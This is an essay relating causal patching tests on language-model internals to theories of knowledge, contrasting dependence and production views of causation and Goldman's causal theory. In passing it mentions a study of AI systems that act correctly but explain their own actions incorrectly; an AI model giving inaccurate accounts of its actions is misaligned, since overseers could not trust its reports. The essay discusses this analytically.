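# Difference-making and production: what causal tests on a language model's internals show about its knowledge

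## Right answers, luck and two causal questions

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. After training on enough text, it does well on factual questions. Given "The capital of France is", it puts most of the probability on "Paris", and researchers commonly say that the model knows the capital of France. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) reports that much of the research credits a model with knowing a fact if it correctly fills in the blank in one sentence about that fact. But the same model may complete one sentence about the capital of Germany with "Berlin" and a reworded version with "Hamburg".

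A right answer therefore doesn't show how the model arrived at it, and researchers have begun to study the model's internals. In one family of tests, they replace part of the model's internal state with the corresponding part from a run on a different input, and check whether the answer changes. If it does, that part of the state made a difference to the answer. Philosophers, too, have long held that knowledge takes more than a right answer. Alvin Goldman proposed in 1967 that a person knows an ordinary fact only if a causal process connects the fact to the person's belief. Both the tests and the theory concern causes, but it is far from obvious that they concern the same causal relation, or even the same causes.

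### Why a justified true belief can fall short

Twentieth-century philosophers widely discussed a definition on which a person knows something when it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. Someone who is certain for no reason that a coin will land heads doesn't know it will, even if the belief turns out to be true.

The clause does not rule out all luck, as Gettier showed in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without realising it. His belief is true, and he has reasoned correctly from good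 evidence. But he does not know it, because the coins in his own pocket make the belief true, while his reasons all concern Jones.

The philosopher John Turri, following Linda Zagzebski, describes a recipe for cases like this. It starts with a justified belief, adds bad luck that would normally make the belief false (the president is wrong about Jones), then adds good luck that cancels the bad (Smith happens to have ten coins). The resulting belief is justified and true, but its truth is unrelated to its justification.

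An anti-luck condition is a further requirement on true belief, meant to exclude cases like Smith's. The simplest version says only that the belief must not be true merely by luck, but doesn't explain what that means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) shows why an explanation is needed with the example of someone who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle, reads it and corrects many mistaken beliefs. The winner got the book by luck but still learns from it. A useful anti-luck condition has to exclude Smith and admit the raffle winner, so it must specify what connection between belief and fact Smith lacks.

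The idea that knowledge excludes harmful luck is among the most widely accepted in this subject. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* finds it in writers from Bertrand Russell onward. Agreement on individual cases is less secure than it was. Hetherington (2016), in *Gettier problem*, notes that philosophers now question whether the standard intuitions about Gettier's cases are as well founded as they once seemed.

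A language model could have the same problem. Suppose all a model had learned about capitals was to name each country's largest city. It would answer "Paris" for France, and that one question could not distinguish it from a model with better grounds. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) draws a different parallel with Gettier's cases, using AI systems that act correctly but explain their actions incorrectly. That parallel seems looser, because an explanation is a further output and can be wrong even when a good process produced the action. Whether a right answer is lucky depends on the process that produced it, which is a reason to examine the model's internals as well as what it writes about itself.

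### Belief in a thin sense

Nearly all philosophers hold that knowing something involves believing it, so asking what a model knows presupposes that it has something like beliefs. A causal test needs only a minimal notion of belief, on which a model has a belief when one of its internal states represents something and guides its answers.

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, use nearly this notion. In their leading example, a prompt cites the BBC for the claim that New York is the capital of France and then asks for the capital. They treat the model's internal representations of Paris and New York as competing beliefs. When they amplified a chosen belief, they steered the final answer towards it with success rates between 66.7% and 85.4%. A representation of Paris is true or false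 only as an answer to the question asked, so the content relevant to knowledge is that Paris is the capital of France.

The requirement that the state guide the answers matters because a model can contain information without using it. Tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, as *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) points out, but the snow has no beliefs. Researchers can also misidentify the information in a model. They often look for beliefs with a probe, a small separate program trained to read true or false off the model's internal states. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) cites one probe whose accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences. That probe had probably not found the model's view of what is true.

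Many writers would not call a state a belief even if it guides a model's answers. According to *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), language models have no internal mechanisms for forming, holding or revising beliefs, and distinguish only more likely from less likely continuations of a text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that arguments of this type rest on inferring how a system works from what its training rewarded. The same inference would show that humans do not track the truth, since natural selection rewarded reproduction. This reply counters an argument against models having beliefs, but does not establish that they have any. Herrmann and Levinstein hold that a belief-like state should not only guide answers but also be accurate where the model ought to be right, coherent across rewordings and logical combinations, and uniform across subjects.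 They leave open whether any model has such states.

Hofweber and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, but object that these states may still not be beliefs. A belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas imagining something false is not a failure. In a model trained only to predict text, an internal state fails only when it predicts text badly, so on this view it is not a belief. Later training that rewards truthful answers could change that. Intervening on the state can show what it does but not what standard it ought to meet, so it does not answer this objection.

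The behavioural evidence on whether language models have beliefs is mixed. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 1,500 cases, 500 in each of three areas, one of which was whether to test a patient for kidney disease. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well, and Smolin and Wilder interpret this number as a degree of belief. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, however, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) found that conversational pressure without any relevant evidence could make models abandon or suspend claims as basic as 2 + 2 = 4, though some newer models held out longer. These results are compatible, because a state can organise a model's answers across many framings and still give way under sustained argument. The thin notion of belief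 requires only that the state guide the answer on the occasion in question, so any conclusion about knowledge that rests on this notion depends on such states counting as beliefs.

### The parts of a transformer

Most language models today are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

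Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this process in a way that much later work has adopted. They call the vector at each token position, as it passes from layer to layer, the residual stream. A layer does not replace the stream. It computes something from it and adds the result back in. In a common design,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

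where $h_\ell$ is the stream at one token position after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is what the layer's attention heads add and $m_\ell$ is what its feed-forward network adds. The stream is therefore a running sum: the token's original vector plus everything that every layer so far has contributed at that position. Researchers say that components "read from" and "write to" the stream, which is shorthand for multiplying it by a matrix and adding a vector to it.

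Attention heads move information between token positions. When the model processes "The capital of France is", a head at "is" assigns a weight to each position up to and including its own, takes a weighted sum of material from the streams there, and adds the result to the stream at "is". Without attention, that stream would contain nothing about France. The feed-forward network works on one position at a time. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe a popular interpretation of this network as a memory, in which some of its parameters detect patterns in the stream and others supply what to add when a pattern is present.

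After the last layer, the model multiplies the final stream vector by one more matrix, which yields a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their logits. If the logit for "Paris" is 2 higher than the logit for "Lyon", the model treats "Paris" as about 7.4 times as probable.

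Because the final stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each component that wrote to the stream. Ferrando and colleagues note that this split is exact only if one holds the scale fixed, because the model rescales vectors along the way. A component's own term is seldom its whole effect, since later components read what it wrote. An early head might add nothing directly to the logit for "Paris" and still be essential, because a later head depends on the information it moved. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some components erase what others have written.

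All communication between a transformer's layers and positions goes through the residual stream, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out in a formal proposition. This makes transformers unusually convenient for experiments, because replacing the stream after a given layer, at every position, replaces all the input to the remaining layers.

### The route from fact to answer

A model has no direct contact with France. When it answers correctly from what it picked up in training, the route from the fact to the answer has five steps:

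fact → text about the fact → trained weights → internal state → answer

Paris is the capital of France, and people in a position to know this write it down. Developers gather such text and train the model on it. As Herrmann and Levinstein describe the procedure, the model receives the opening of a passage and predicts the next token, and the training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly so that the actual next token would get a higher probability another time. The weights are the numbers in the matrices that the components use. Most chat models then go through further training on people's ratings of their answers. After training, the weights normally stay fixed from one question to the next, but the internal state changes. It consists of activations, which are numbers the network computes afresh for each input, and something among them inclines the model towards "Paris". The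 remaining layers turn that into logits, and the logits into an answer.

The prompt can also supply content. In the BBC example, New York enters the internal state from the user's text, alongside whatever the weights contribute about Paris. Similarly, when a model looks up a web page while answering, the fact reaches it partly through text it never saw in training.

Luck can enter at any point on this route. Suppose a hoaxer makes up 1847 as the founding year of a small town, and every document about the town in the training data copies the hoax. By coincidence, settlers did found the town in 1847. A model trained on those documents could have an internal state that carries the date and firmly controls its answer. The answer would be right by luck, much as Smith's belief about the ten coins was.

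Drawing a conclusion about knowledge from a causal test therefore requires knowing which part of the route the test examines. Patching tests, meaning all tests that put an internal state from one run into another and read the output, examine the part from the internal state to the answer. The weights, the training text and the fact that Paris is the capital of France stay the same throughout. To test the earlier part, researchers would have to do something else, such as change the training text and retrain the model.

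We can also ask which kind of causation the test detects on the part of the route it examines. It could be dependence, or difference-making, which means that the effect would have been different had the cause been different. It could also be production, which means that the cause brings about the effect through a connected series of intermediate events. This question is separate from how much of the route the test covers. Retraining a model on altered text would cover much more of the route than a patching test does, but it would still test for dependence. Theories of knowledge divide along a similar line. *Causal or Conditional or Explanatory-Relation Accounts* (1996), by Alan H. Goldman (not Alvin Goldman), separates accounts on which the fact must help cause the belief from accounts on which the person would not have held the belief had it been false.

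## Dependence and production: two ways of being a cause

Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and the bottle shatters. Without her throw it would have stayed whole, so the throw made a difference. The rock also flew to the bottle and struck it, so a connected series of events led from the throw to the shattering. In everyday cases both descriptions are true, and people rarely need to say which they mean by "cause". Philosophers had to choose once they found cases in which only one is true. Some of these cases are simple enough to write as circuits with a few parts.

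### What would have happened otherwise

David Lewis gave the best-known account of causation as dependence in 1973. On his account, if c and e are distinct events that both occurred, e causally depends on c if and only if e would not have occurred had c not occurred. The events must be distinct because parts and wholes would otherwise count as causes and effects. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), you would not have written "Larry" if you had not written "rr", but writing "rr" did not cause you to write "Larry".

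To work out what would have happened without c, Lewis compares possible worlds, meaning complete ways the world might have been. The relevant world is the one without c that differs least from ours. Typically, it matches ours until just before c, when a small violation of the laws of nature prevents c, and then it develops by the actual laws. Suppose a fall in air pressure moves a barometer's needle and later brings a storm. If the needle had not moved, the pressure would still have fallen and the storm would still have come, so the storm doesn't depend on the needle. Lewis excludes what he calls backtracking, which is reasoning that changes the past to fit the supposition, such as arguing that a still needle would have meant steady pressure and hence no storm.

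In a 2003 book, James Woodward replaced Lewis's small miracle with an idealised experiment. He treats causes and effects as variables. X is a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probability of its values. An intervention must set the value of X, override whatever else normally determines X, affect Y only through X, and be uncorrelated with causes of Y that bypass X. Turning the barometer's needle by hand meets these conditions. Giving a patient a pill may not count as an intervention on the level of a drug in the blood, because the pill may also raise the patient's hopes, and hope may speed recovery. Woodward calls X a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if an intervention on X would change Y while other interventions hold every remaining variable in the set fixed.

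Lewis wanted to define causation in noncausal terms. Woodward cannot do that, since an intervention is already a kind of cause, but he can say which experiments would reveal a causal relation. They also differ over what replaces the cause. Lewis asks us to imagine the event "completely and cleanly excised from history", whereas Woodward sets a variable to some other value, and the result can depend on which value is chosen. This difference matters in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia. Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. She would have stayed well if she had left the shop with nothing, but she would still have fallen ill if she had paid for the cake.

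Both accounts are easy to apply to a system described by structural equations. In each equation, the variables on the right determine the variable on the left, and not the other way round. To find out what would have happened if a variable had taken another value, we replace its equation with that value, leave the other equations unchanged, and recalculate.

### Production without dependence

Ned Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), argued that dependence is only one of two causal relations. The other is production. His circuits consist of idealised neurons that either fire (1) or do not (0). This one is a case of preemption, in which one cause brings about the effect while a backup stands ready:

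$$D = C, \qquad B = A \wedge \neg C, \qquad E = D \vee B$$

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". A and C both fire. C makes D fire, and D makes E fire. C also stops B from firing. Without C, A would have made B fire, and B would have made E fire.

| | A | C | D | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

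C is clearly a cause of E and A is not, but E doesn't depend on C, because the backup takes over when C is silent. An experimenter who switched C off and watched only E would see no change and might conclude that C had played no part. Researchers have found backups of this kind in language models, so the same problem can arise there.

Lewis dealt with preemption by defining causation as a chain of dependences. D depends on C. E depends on D, because if only D is set to 0, C still fires and blocks B, so E does not fire. C therefore counts as a cause of E. No chain runs from A to E, because B does not fire whether or not A does.

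This remedy fails when the backup is still running at the moment of the effect. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, Suzy slightly earlier. Her rock shatters the bottle, and his flies through the space where it stood. The shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's throw or on any stage of her rock's flight, because Billy's rock was on its way throughout. Lewis later proposed counting differences in when and how the bottle shatters, as well as whether it does. Hall replies with a variation that Stephen Yablo suggested. Billy throws a computer-guided rock, which would have corrected for the slightest change in Suzy's throw and shattered the bottle at exactly the same moment and in the same way. Suzy's throw is still the cause, but it makes no difference to whether, when or how the bottle shatters.

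Lewis had another idea. The process that runs from Suzy's throw to the shattering is just like one in a world without Billy, where the shattering does depend on her throw. Perhaps that likeness is enough for causation. One could also require an unbroken series of events between cause and effect, which Suzy's throw has and Billy's lacks. Hall observes that these remedies rest on three theses about causation:

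- *Transitivity*: whatever causes one of an event's causes is also a cause of that event.
- *Locality*: a continuous series of intermediate causes, unbroken in space and time, connects causes to their effects.
- *Intrinsicness*: given the laws of nature, the character of the events in a process settles what causes what within it, whatever is going on elsewhere.

Anyone who analyses causation as dependence accepts the thesis Hall calls *Dependence*, that if one event depends on a second, distinct event, the second is a cause of the first. Hall adds *Omissions*, the thesis that an event's failure to occur can be a cause or an effect. A gardener's failure to water a plant can cause its death. He argues that Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness cannot hold of the same relation as Dependence and Omissions.

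### Dependence without production

Hall's argument turns on double prevention, in which one event stops a second event that would have stopped a third. Suzy, now a bomber pilot, is flying to a target. Far away Billy, her escort, shoots down an enemy fighter that would otherwise have shot her down, and the bombing goes ahead. The corresponding circuit uses the letters afresh:

$$E = B \wedge \neg C, \qquad F = E, \qquad G = A \wedge \neg F$$

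A is Suzy's flight, B is the enemy's presence, C is Billy's shot and G is the bombing. A, B and C all fire. E and F are stages of the attack, which never happens.

| | A | B | C | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

G depends on C, so C is a cause of G by the thesis of Dependence. But the steps between them are all events that don't happen. C keeps E from firing, so F doesn't fire either, and G fires because A has set it off and nothing interferes.

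If Billy's shot is a cause of the bombing, Locality is hard to defend. The fight can take place hundreds of miles from Suzy, who need not know about it, and nothing travels from it to her plane. Some philosophers fill the gap with a causal chain of absences, such as the enemy's failure to approach and failure to aim. Hall replies that these absences, if they have locations at all, are where the enemy would have been. That need not be anywhere on Suzy's actual route, because she might have swerved if the enemy had attacked.

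Treating dependence as sufficient for causation also conflicts with Intrinsicness. Suppose that the enemy pilot was waiting for radio instructions when Billy fired, and that the base would have ordered an attack on Suzy. In that case the bombing depends on Billy's shot. Now suppose instead that the base would have ordered the pilot home. Billy's shot, the crash, Suzy's flight and the bombing can all be exactly as before, yet the bombing no longer depends on the shot, because officers at a distant base had different intentions. One could save Intrinsicness by counting the officers' intention to attack Suzy among the causes of the bombing, but Hall thinks that is ridiculous.

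Omissions raise the same difficulties. An absence has no intrinsic features to which Intrinsicness could apply, and no clear place in a continuous series of events. If the enemy's absence is a cause of the bombing, its importance also depends on what an enemy would have done.

### Why dependence is not transitive

The clash with Transitivity can be checked line by line. Billy sees that Suzy is about to throw a rock at a window and runs to stop her. He trips on a root, she throws, and the window breaks. Let S stand for Suzy's setting out to throw, R for Billy's run, T for his trip and W for the window's breaking:

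$$T = R, \qquad W = S \wedge \neg(R \wedge \neg T)$$

The window breaks if Suzy sets out to throw and Billy either doesn't run or trips. In fact, Suzy sets out to throw (S = 1), Billy runs (R = 1) and trips (T = 1), and the window breaks (W = 1).

If R is set to 0, T is 0, so the trip depends on the run. If R stays at 1 and T is set to 0, Billy reaches Suzy in time and W is 0, so the breaking depends on the trip. But if R is set to 0 and its effects are followed through to W, T is 0, Billy isn't running, and W is still 1. The breaking therefore doesn't depend on the run, even though the trip depends on the run and the breaking depends on the trip.

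Lewis's definition by chains therefore makes Billy's attempt to save the window a cause of its breaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts another of Hall's examples with the same form, in which a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards her, ducks and walks on. Her walking on depends on her ducking, and her ducking depends on the boulder, but it is odd to call the boulder a cause of the rest of the hike. Lewis accepted such results. He thought people reject them because they confuse what generally leads to what with what happened on this occasion. Running to stop someone generally does prevent the damage, but here it led to the trip. This answer is consistent, but it is hard to see what one would learn from being told that the run was a cause of the breaking. Hall points out that nobody would cite the run to explain the broken window or blame Billy for it.

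Giving up chains would also be a problem for Lewis, since he needs them to count C as a cause in the preemption circuit. Hall keeps all five theses by dividing them between two relations. Dependence and Omissions are true of dependence, while Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness are true of production. On this view, the run helps to produce the trip, but the breaking only depends on the trip, which stopped Billy from preventing the breaking. Because the two links are of different kinds, we can't conclude from them that the run helped to produce the breaking or that the breaking depends on the run.

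Hall admits that his argument doesn't fully support this division. He shows that Dependence and Omissions each conflict with each of the other three theses, but not that the theses within each group belong together, and he adopts the grouping as a working hypothesis.

### Hall's definition of production

Hall thinks dependence needs no analysis beyond the counterfactual itself. For production he offers a tentative definition, limited to deterministic laws without backward causation or action across gaps in time. The definition starts from sufficient sets. A set of events at one time is sufficient for a later event e if, given the laws, e would follow if those events and no others occurred at that time. The set is minimally sufficient if no smaller set within it is sufficient.

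In the double prevention circuit, A, B and C fire at the same moment. Given the wiring, if A alone had fired, E and F would have stayed silent and G would have fired, so {A} is sufficient. The set {A, B} is not, because without C, B would have prevented G from firing. The set {A, B, C} is sufficient but not minimal, since it contains {A}. No set without A can make G fire, so {A} is the only minimally sufficient set. Hall concludes that C, which is not in that set, does not help to produce G. C matters only because B fires, and when we test whether {A} is sufficient, we suppose that B does not fire.

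In the preemption circuit, the same test yields two minimally sufficient sets for E, {C} and {A}, so Hall applies Intrinsicness. If A is silent, {C} is the only minimally sufficient set at the start and {D} is the only one a step later, so the history of E runs from C through D. The same series of firings occurs in the actual circuit, so C produces E there too. If C is silent, the history of E runs from A through B. But B never fires in the actual circuit, so no actual series of firings matches that history, and A does not produce E.

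The definition needs one more condition, because a double preventer can sometimes belong to the only minimally sufficient set. Suppose that C both starts the process leading to E and triggers a threat to it, and that A blocks the threat:

$$D = C, \qquad B = C \wedge \neg A, \qquad E = D \wedge \neg B$$

When A and C both fire, E fires. C alone would not be enough, because B would then block E, so the minimally sufficient set at the start is {A, C}. But a step later the set is {D}, and the only producer of D is C, so tracing back through D leads to C but not to A. Hall therefore requires that tracing the producers back one step at a time lead to the same events as the direct test. When each moment has only one minimally sufficient set and the sets fit together in this way, Hall calls them a pure causal history. One event is a proximate cause of another if both belong to a series of events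 that matches a pure causal history, and production is a chain of proximate causes.

Matching is the weak point of Hall's account. When Billy's rock is also in the air, its gravity very slightly alters the path of Suzy's rock, so her throw never exactly matches the one in a world without Billy. Hall therefore needs to define a close enough match, and he leaves that for other work.

### Physical processes

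Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe described production in terms of physics. *Productive Causation*, a draft paper by Yuval Abrams, summarises their conserved quantity theory as the view that causation consists in processes that possess a conserved quantity, such as energy or momentum, and in interactions where they exchange it. Suzy's rock transfers some of its momentum to the bottle, while Billy's arrives too late to transfer any. In the wartime story, Billy's bullets exchange momentum with the enemy's plane but not with Suzy's. The theory therefore matches Hall's account of what produces what in these cases, without reference to what would have happened otherwise.

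Dowe counts an object's mere continuation as causal. A spaceship drifting through empty space at constant speed exchanges nothing with its surroundings, but Dowe holds that its earlier states cause its later ones. He uses the example against older theories that require a cause to transfer something to its effect. De Vreese and Weber (2008), in *Confusion and Bad Arguments in the Conceptual Analysis of Causation*, object that physics doesn't settle whether this is causation. We can predict the ship's motion from Newton's first law, but whether its inertia causes that motion depends on how we use the word "cause", and there Dowe is relying on his own intuition.

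One could also combine processes with structural equations. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, argues that causal models describe causation between types of event, whereas processes account for causation between particular events. Hall divides causation differently, since his dependence and production are both relations between particular events. For Hall, Billy's shot that day is a cause of that bombing in the sense of dependence, though no process connects them.

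### Whether production is the only kind of causation

Dowe calls the relation in cases of omission and prevention "quasi-causation" and denies that it is real causation. De Vreese and Weber complain that he applies a double standard, because he rejects rival theories when they conflict with ordinary judgements about causes but says that ordinary speakers are mistaken when their judgements conflict with his own theory.

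Abrams defends a similar view and pays more attention to why people disagree with it. If someone pulls a plant out of its pot and it dies, people readily call that person a cause of its death. They are less sure about a gardener who fails to water it, and their doubts grow when they notice that the Queen of England did not water it either. The death depends on the gardener's failure and the Queen's in the same way. Abrams concludes that neither is a cause. A biochemical process killed the plant, and the gardener is responsible because of a duty to stop that process. He grants that dependence is important for explaining events and deciding what to do, but thinks this is because explanation is always about what depends on what, whether or not causes are involved. In his view, causal dependences exist only because something produces something else.

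Jonathan Schaffer raises two objections to views of this kind. One concerns what use the word "cause" would still have, since the relation that Dowe excludes is the one people use to predict, explain, plan and assign blame. Schaffer says, in a line Abrams quotes, that this relation "paddles, waddles, and quacks like causation". Abrams answers this objection by separating causation from explanation.

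The other difficulty is harder to answer because it concerns cases that everyone counts as causation. In many guns, a catch holds back a spring-loaded hammer, and pulling the trigger moves the catch. The finger supplies none of the energy that drives the hammer. It only removes what was preventing the shot, so firing the gun is double prevention. Muscles work in a similar way. A nerve signal releases calcium inside the muscle, and the calcium shifts a protein that had been covering the places where the muscle's filaments can grip one another. The filaments then pull, using energy they had already stored. Even Suzy's rock throw, the standard example of production, therefore begins with double prevention rather than production. If double prevention is not causation, people who pull triggers don't cause deaths, and Suzy's decision to throw doesn't cause her arm to move.

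Something Hall says about a different example suggests a possible reply. Imagine a component that fires only when it receives signals from both C and D, and that then makes E fire. It looks as if C and D together produce E. But the inside of the component might work like this:

$$B = C \wedge \neg D, \qquad E = C \wedge \neg B$$

Substituting the equation for B into the equation for E gives $E = C \wedge D$, so the component's outward behavior is unchanged, but inside it D only stops B from stopping E. Hall responds that claims about production are relative to a level of description. D helps to produce the component's firing if one describes the component as a single unit, but not if one describes its inner parts. Similarly, the trigger pull produces the shot when one describes the gun as a whole, but not when one describes its catch and spring. This preserves the ordinary judgment about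 guns, but it makes production less of a plain physical fact than Dowe or Abrams would like. To determine whether one part of a complicated system produces an effect, one must first specify how finely to describe the system.

### Attempts at a single account

Other philosophers and computer scientists have looked for a single definition that handles both preemption and double prevention. The best known is Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's, and Christopher Hitchcock has a simpler version. To test whether one event caused another, one picks a route between them, holds the variables off that route at their actual values, changes the supposed cause, and sees whether the effect changes.

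In the preemption circuit, if we hold B at its actual value of 0 and set C to 0, D becomes 0 and B cannot activate E in its place. E is then 0, so C is a cause of E. If we instead hold D at 1 and set A to 0, E is still 1, so A is not a cause. In the double prevention circuit, we don't need to hold anything fixed, and C counts as a cause of G because G depends on it. The method gives the expected answer about preemption without any appeal to chains or production.

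The definition's results can change with the choice of variables. In the equations for Billy's trip, his run doesn't count as a cause of the window breaking. That changes if we add a variable N for his being close to Suzy, so that N = R and the window breaks if S is 1, unless N is 1 and T is 0. To test the route through the trip, we hold N at its actual value of 1 and set R to 0. T and W both become 0, so the run now counts as a cause. This result depends on what would have happened if Billy had been standing upright next to Suzy without having run there. Hitchcock would exclude such cases, since he allows only values that one is willing to take seriously. Halpern and Hitchcock also ask for models whose results stay the same when further variables are added, and by that standard the simpler model looks like the faulty one. The definition therefore needs a theory of what makes a model good,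 and there is no agreed theory.

In *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation*, Beckers and Vennekens raise a related objection to how Halpern and Pearl handle the two rocks. Halpern and Pearl have to consider a situation in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock still misses, although the story says that his aim was good. Beckers and Vennekens prefer to record when each event happens. Billy's rock is then not a cause because it arrived after the bottle had shattered.

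Their own definition starts from production, in a wider sense than Hall's that allows absences as links in the chain. C is a cause of E if C produces E and, had C been absent, its absence would not have produced E. They prove that dependence is stronger than this. E depends on C exactly when C produces E and the absence of C would have produced the absence of E. Dependence therefore implies causation, and causation implies production in their sense.

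The definition plausibly counts C as a cause in double prevention, and plausibly does not count Billy's run as one, because the window would also have broken as a result of his staying put. It treats Hall's two-signal component the same way whether or not one looks inside. But it has the surprising consequence that C is not a cause of E in the preemption circuit. With C absent, B fires and makes E fire, so the absence of C would also have produced E.

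Beckers and Vennekens accept that result. They compare preemption to a case in which an engineer switches a train from one track to another when both lead to the same station. Most people agree that throwing the switch doesn't cause the train's arrival, and the equations have the same form as those for preemption. Beckers and Vennekens suggest that people judge preemption differently because they suspect that the backup might fail. Billy might miss, whereas a railway track seldom breaks. If the model includes that uncertainty, C becomes a cause. This explains some of the intuition, but I doubt it explains all of it, because the backup in the circuit is certain by stipulation and it still seems that C and not A made E fire.

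Beckers and Vennekens report that Hall later gave up the view that there are two concepts of causation. The two circuits still differ, whether or not production and dependence both deserve the name "cause". In the preemption circuit, C produces E although E does not depend on C, while in the double prevention circuit, G depends on C although C does not produce it.

### What each relation is for

Hall supports his distinction by looking at how other areas of philosophy use causation. For an object to persist through time, its earlier stages must help to cause its later ones. Suppose that an electron's presence at one moment merely prevents something that would have prevented an electron's presence at a later moment. The later presence depends on the earlier one, but this doesn't make them the same electron, because persistence requires the earlier stage to help produce the later one.

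Decisions, however, should be based on how the result depends on your choice. Suppose you care only about your team's winning, and you know that it will win if you stay on the bench and will probably lose if you play. You could help to produce a victory only by playing, yet you should obviously stay on the bench.

Explanations draw on both relations. Suzy's throw explains what led up to the window's breaking, because it produced the breaking. If someone asks why the window broke even though Billy had set out to stop her, the answer is that he tripped, and the breaking depended on that. Hall also lists causal accounts of knowledge among philosophers' uses of causation, but he does not examine which relation those accounts need.

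## What Goldman's causal theory of knowledge asks for

Alvin Goldman published his causal theory long before Hall separated dependence from production, so he never says which he means, and we have to infer it from his examples. *A Causal Theory of Knowing* (1967) begins with Gettier's second case. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified and true, but it isn't knowledge. Goldman argues that this is because Brown's being in Barcelona, which makes the belief true, had nothing to do with Smith's believing it. Smith might have known if he had read a letter from Brown postmarked Barcelona.

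### The analysis

On Goldman's analysis, a person knows that p if and only if the fact that p is causally connected in an appropriate way to the person's belief that p. The analysis covers only empirical knowledge. Goldman thinks that justified true belief adequately defines knowledge of other truths, which would include those of mathematics.

Goldman lists processes that count as "appropriate" rather than defining the word: perception, memory, causal chains that the believer correctly reconstructs by warranted inferences, and combinations of these. He leaves the list open, so extrasensory perception could be added if anyone proved it exists. *An Application in Epistemology* (2021), a seminar handout on the theory, gives an example of a connection that should not qualify. Someone falls downstairs and hits their head. The blow scrambles their brain and causes many wild beliefs, including the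 belief that they have just hit their head. That belief is true and the blow caused it, but in the wrong way for knowledge.

For perception, Goldman requires the causal process that normally occurs when people see things, and he leaves it to science to describe that process. If a hologram of a vase hides a real vase behind it, a viewer may correctly believe that a vase is there, but doesn't see that it is. For memory, the earlier belief must be a cause of the later one. Goldman knows, for example, that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809. He supposes that he read this in an encyclopedia he had reason to trust, and has since forgotten where. He can no longer give any evidence for the date, but he still knows it because memory has preserved what he learned. A language model that cannot identify the documents behind its answer would not fail Goldman's test for that reason alone.

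### Reconstructing the chain

Most of the paper concerns knowledge by inference. A traveller sees solidified lava around the countryside and concludes that a nearby mountain erupted centuries ago. If the lava came from the eruption and has lain there ever since, the traveller knows that the mountain erupted. In a second version, someone removes all the lava after the eruption. A century later, someone else who has never heard of the volcano scatters lava to make it look as if there had been a volcano there. The traveller has the same evidence and draws the same true conclusion, but doesn't know it, because the eruption is not a cause of the belief.

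Goldman treats testimony in the same way. A witness sees something happen, believes it happened and says so. A listener hears the witness, infers that the witness believes it, and infers from this that it happened. The listener's inferences retrace the causal chain back to the event. Goldman calls this "correct reconstruction" and requires it for knowledge by inference.

A case with an unbroken causal chain shows why this condition is needed. A reporter observes an event and files an accurate story, but a misprint adds the word "not", so the printed story says the event didn't happen. A reader overlooks the "not" and believes that it did. The event caused the story, which caused the printed text, which caused the belief. Still, the reader doesn't know that the event happened, because he wrongly thinks the newspaper printed what the reporter wrote.

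A reader can lack knowledge even when the belief depends on the fact. The belief of the reader who missed the "not" may not depend on the event, because if the event had not happened, the newspaper might have correctly denied it and the reader would have believed in it anyway. But the belief does depend on the fact in a variant by Ralph Baergen, which Hauptli (2013) recounts in *Hauptli's Lectures on Goldman's "A Causal Theory of Knowing"*. Chicago wins a hockey game 3 to 1 and the newspaper prints 8 to 1. In one copy the left side of the 8 has faded, and its reader takes it for a 3. Suppose that the newspaper would have printed any other score correctly. The reader would then have believed something different if Chicago had scored two goals or four. The belief depends on the score, and an unbroken causal chain connects them, but the reader doesn't know the score. Correct reconstruction is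 therefore a requirement beyond any causal connection. A patching test does not test for it, because it shows only whether an internal state affects an answer.

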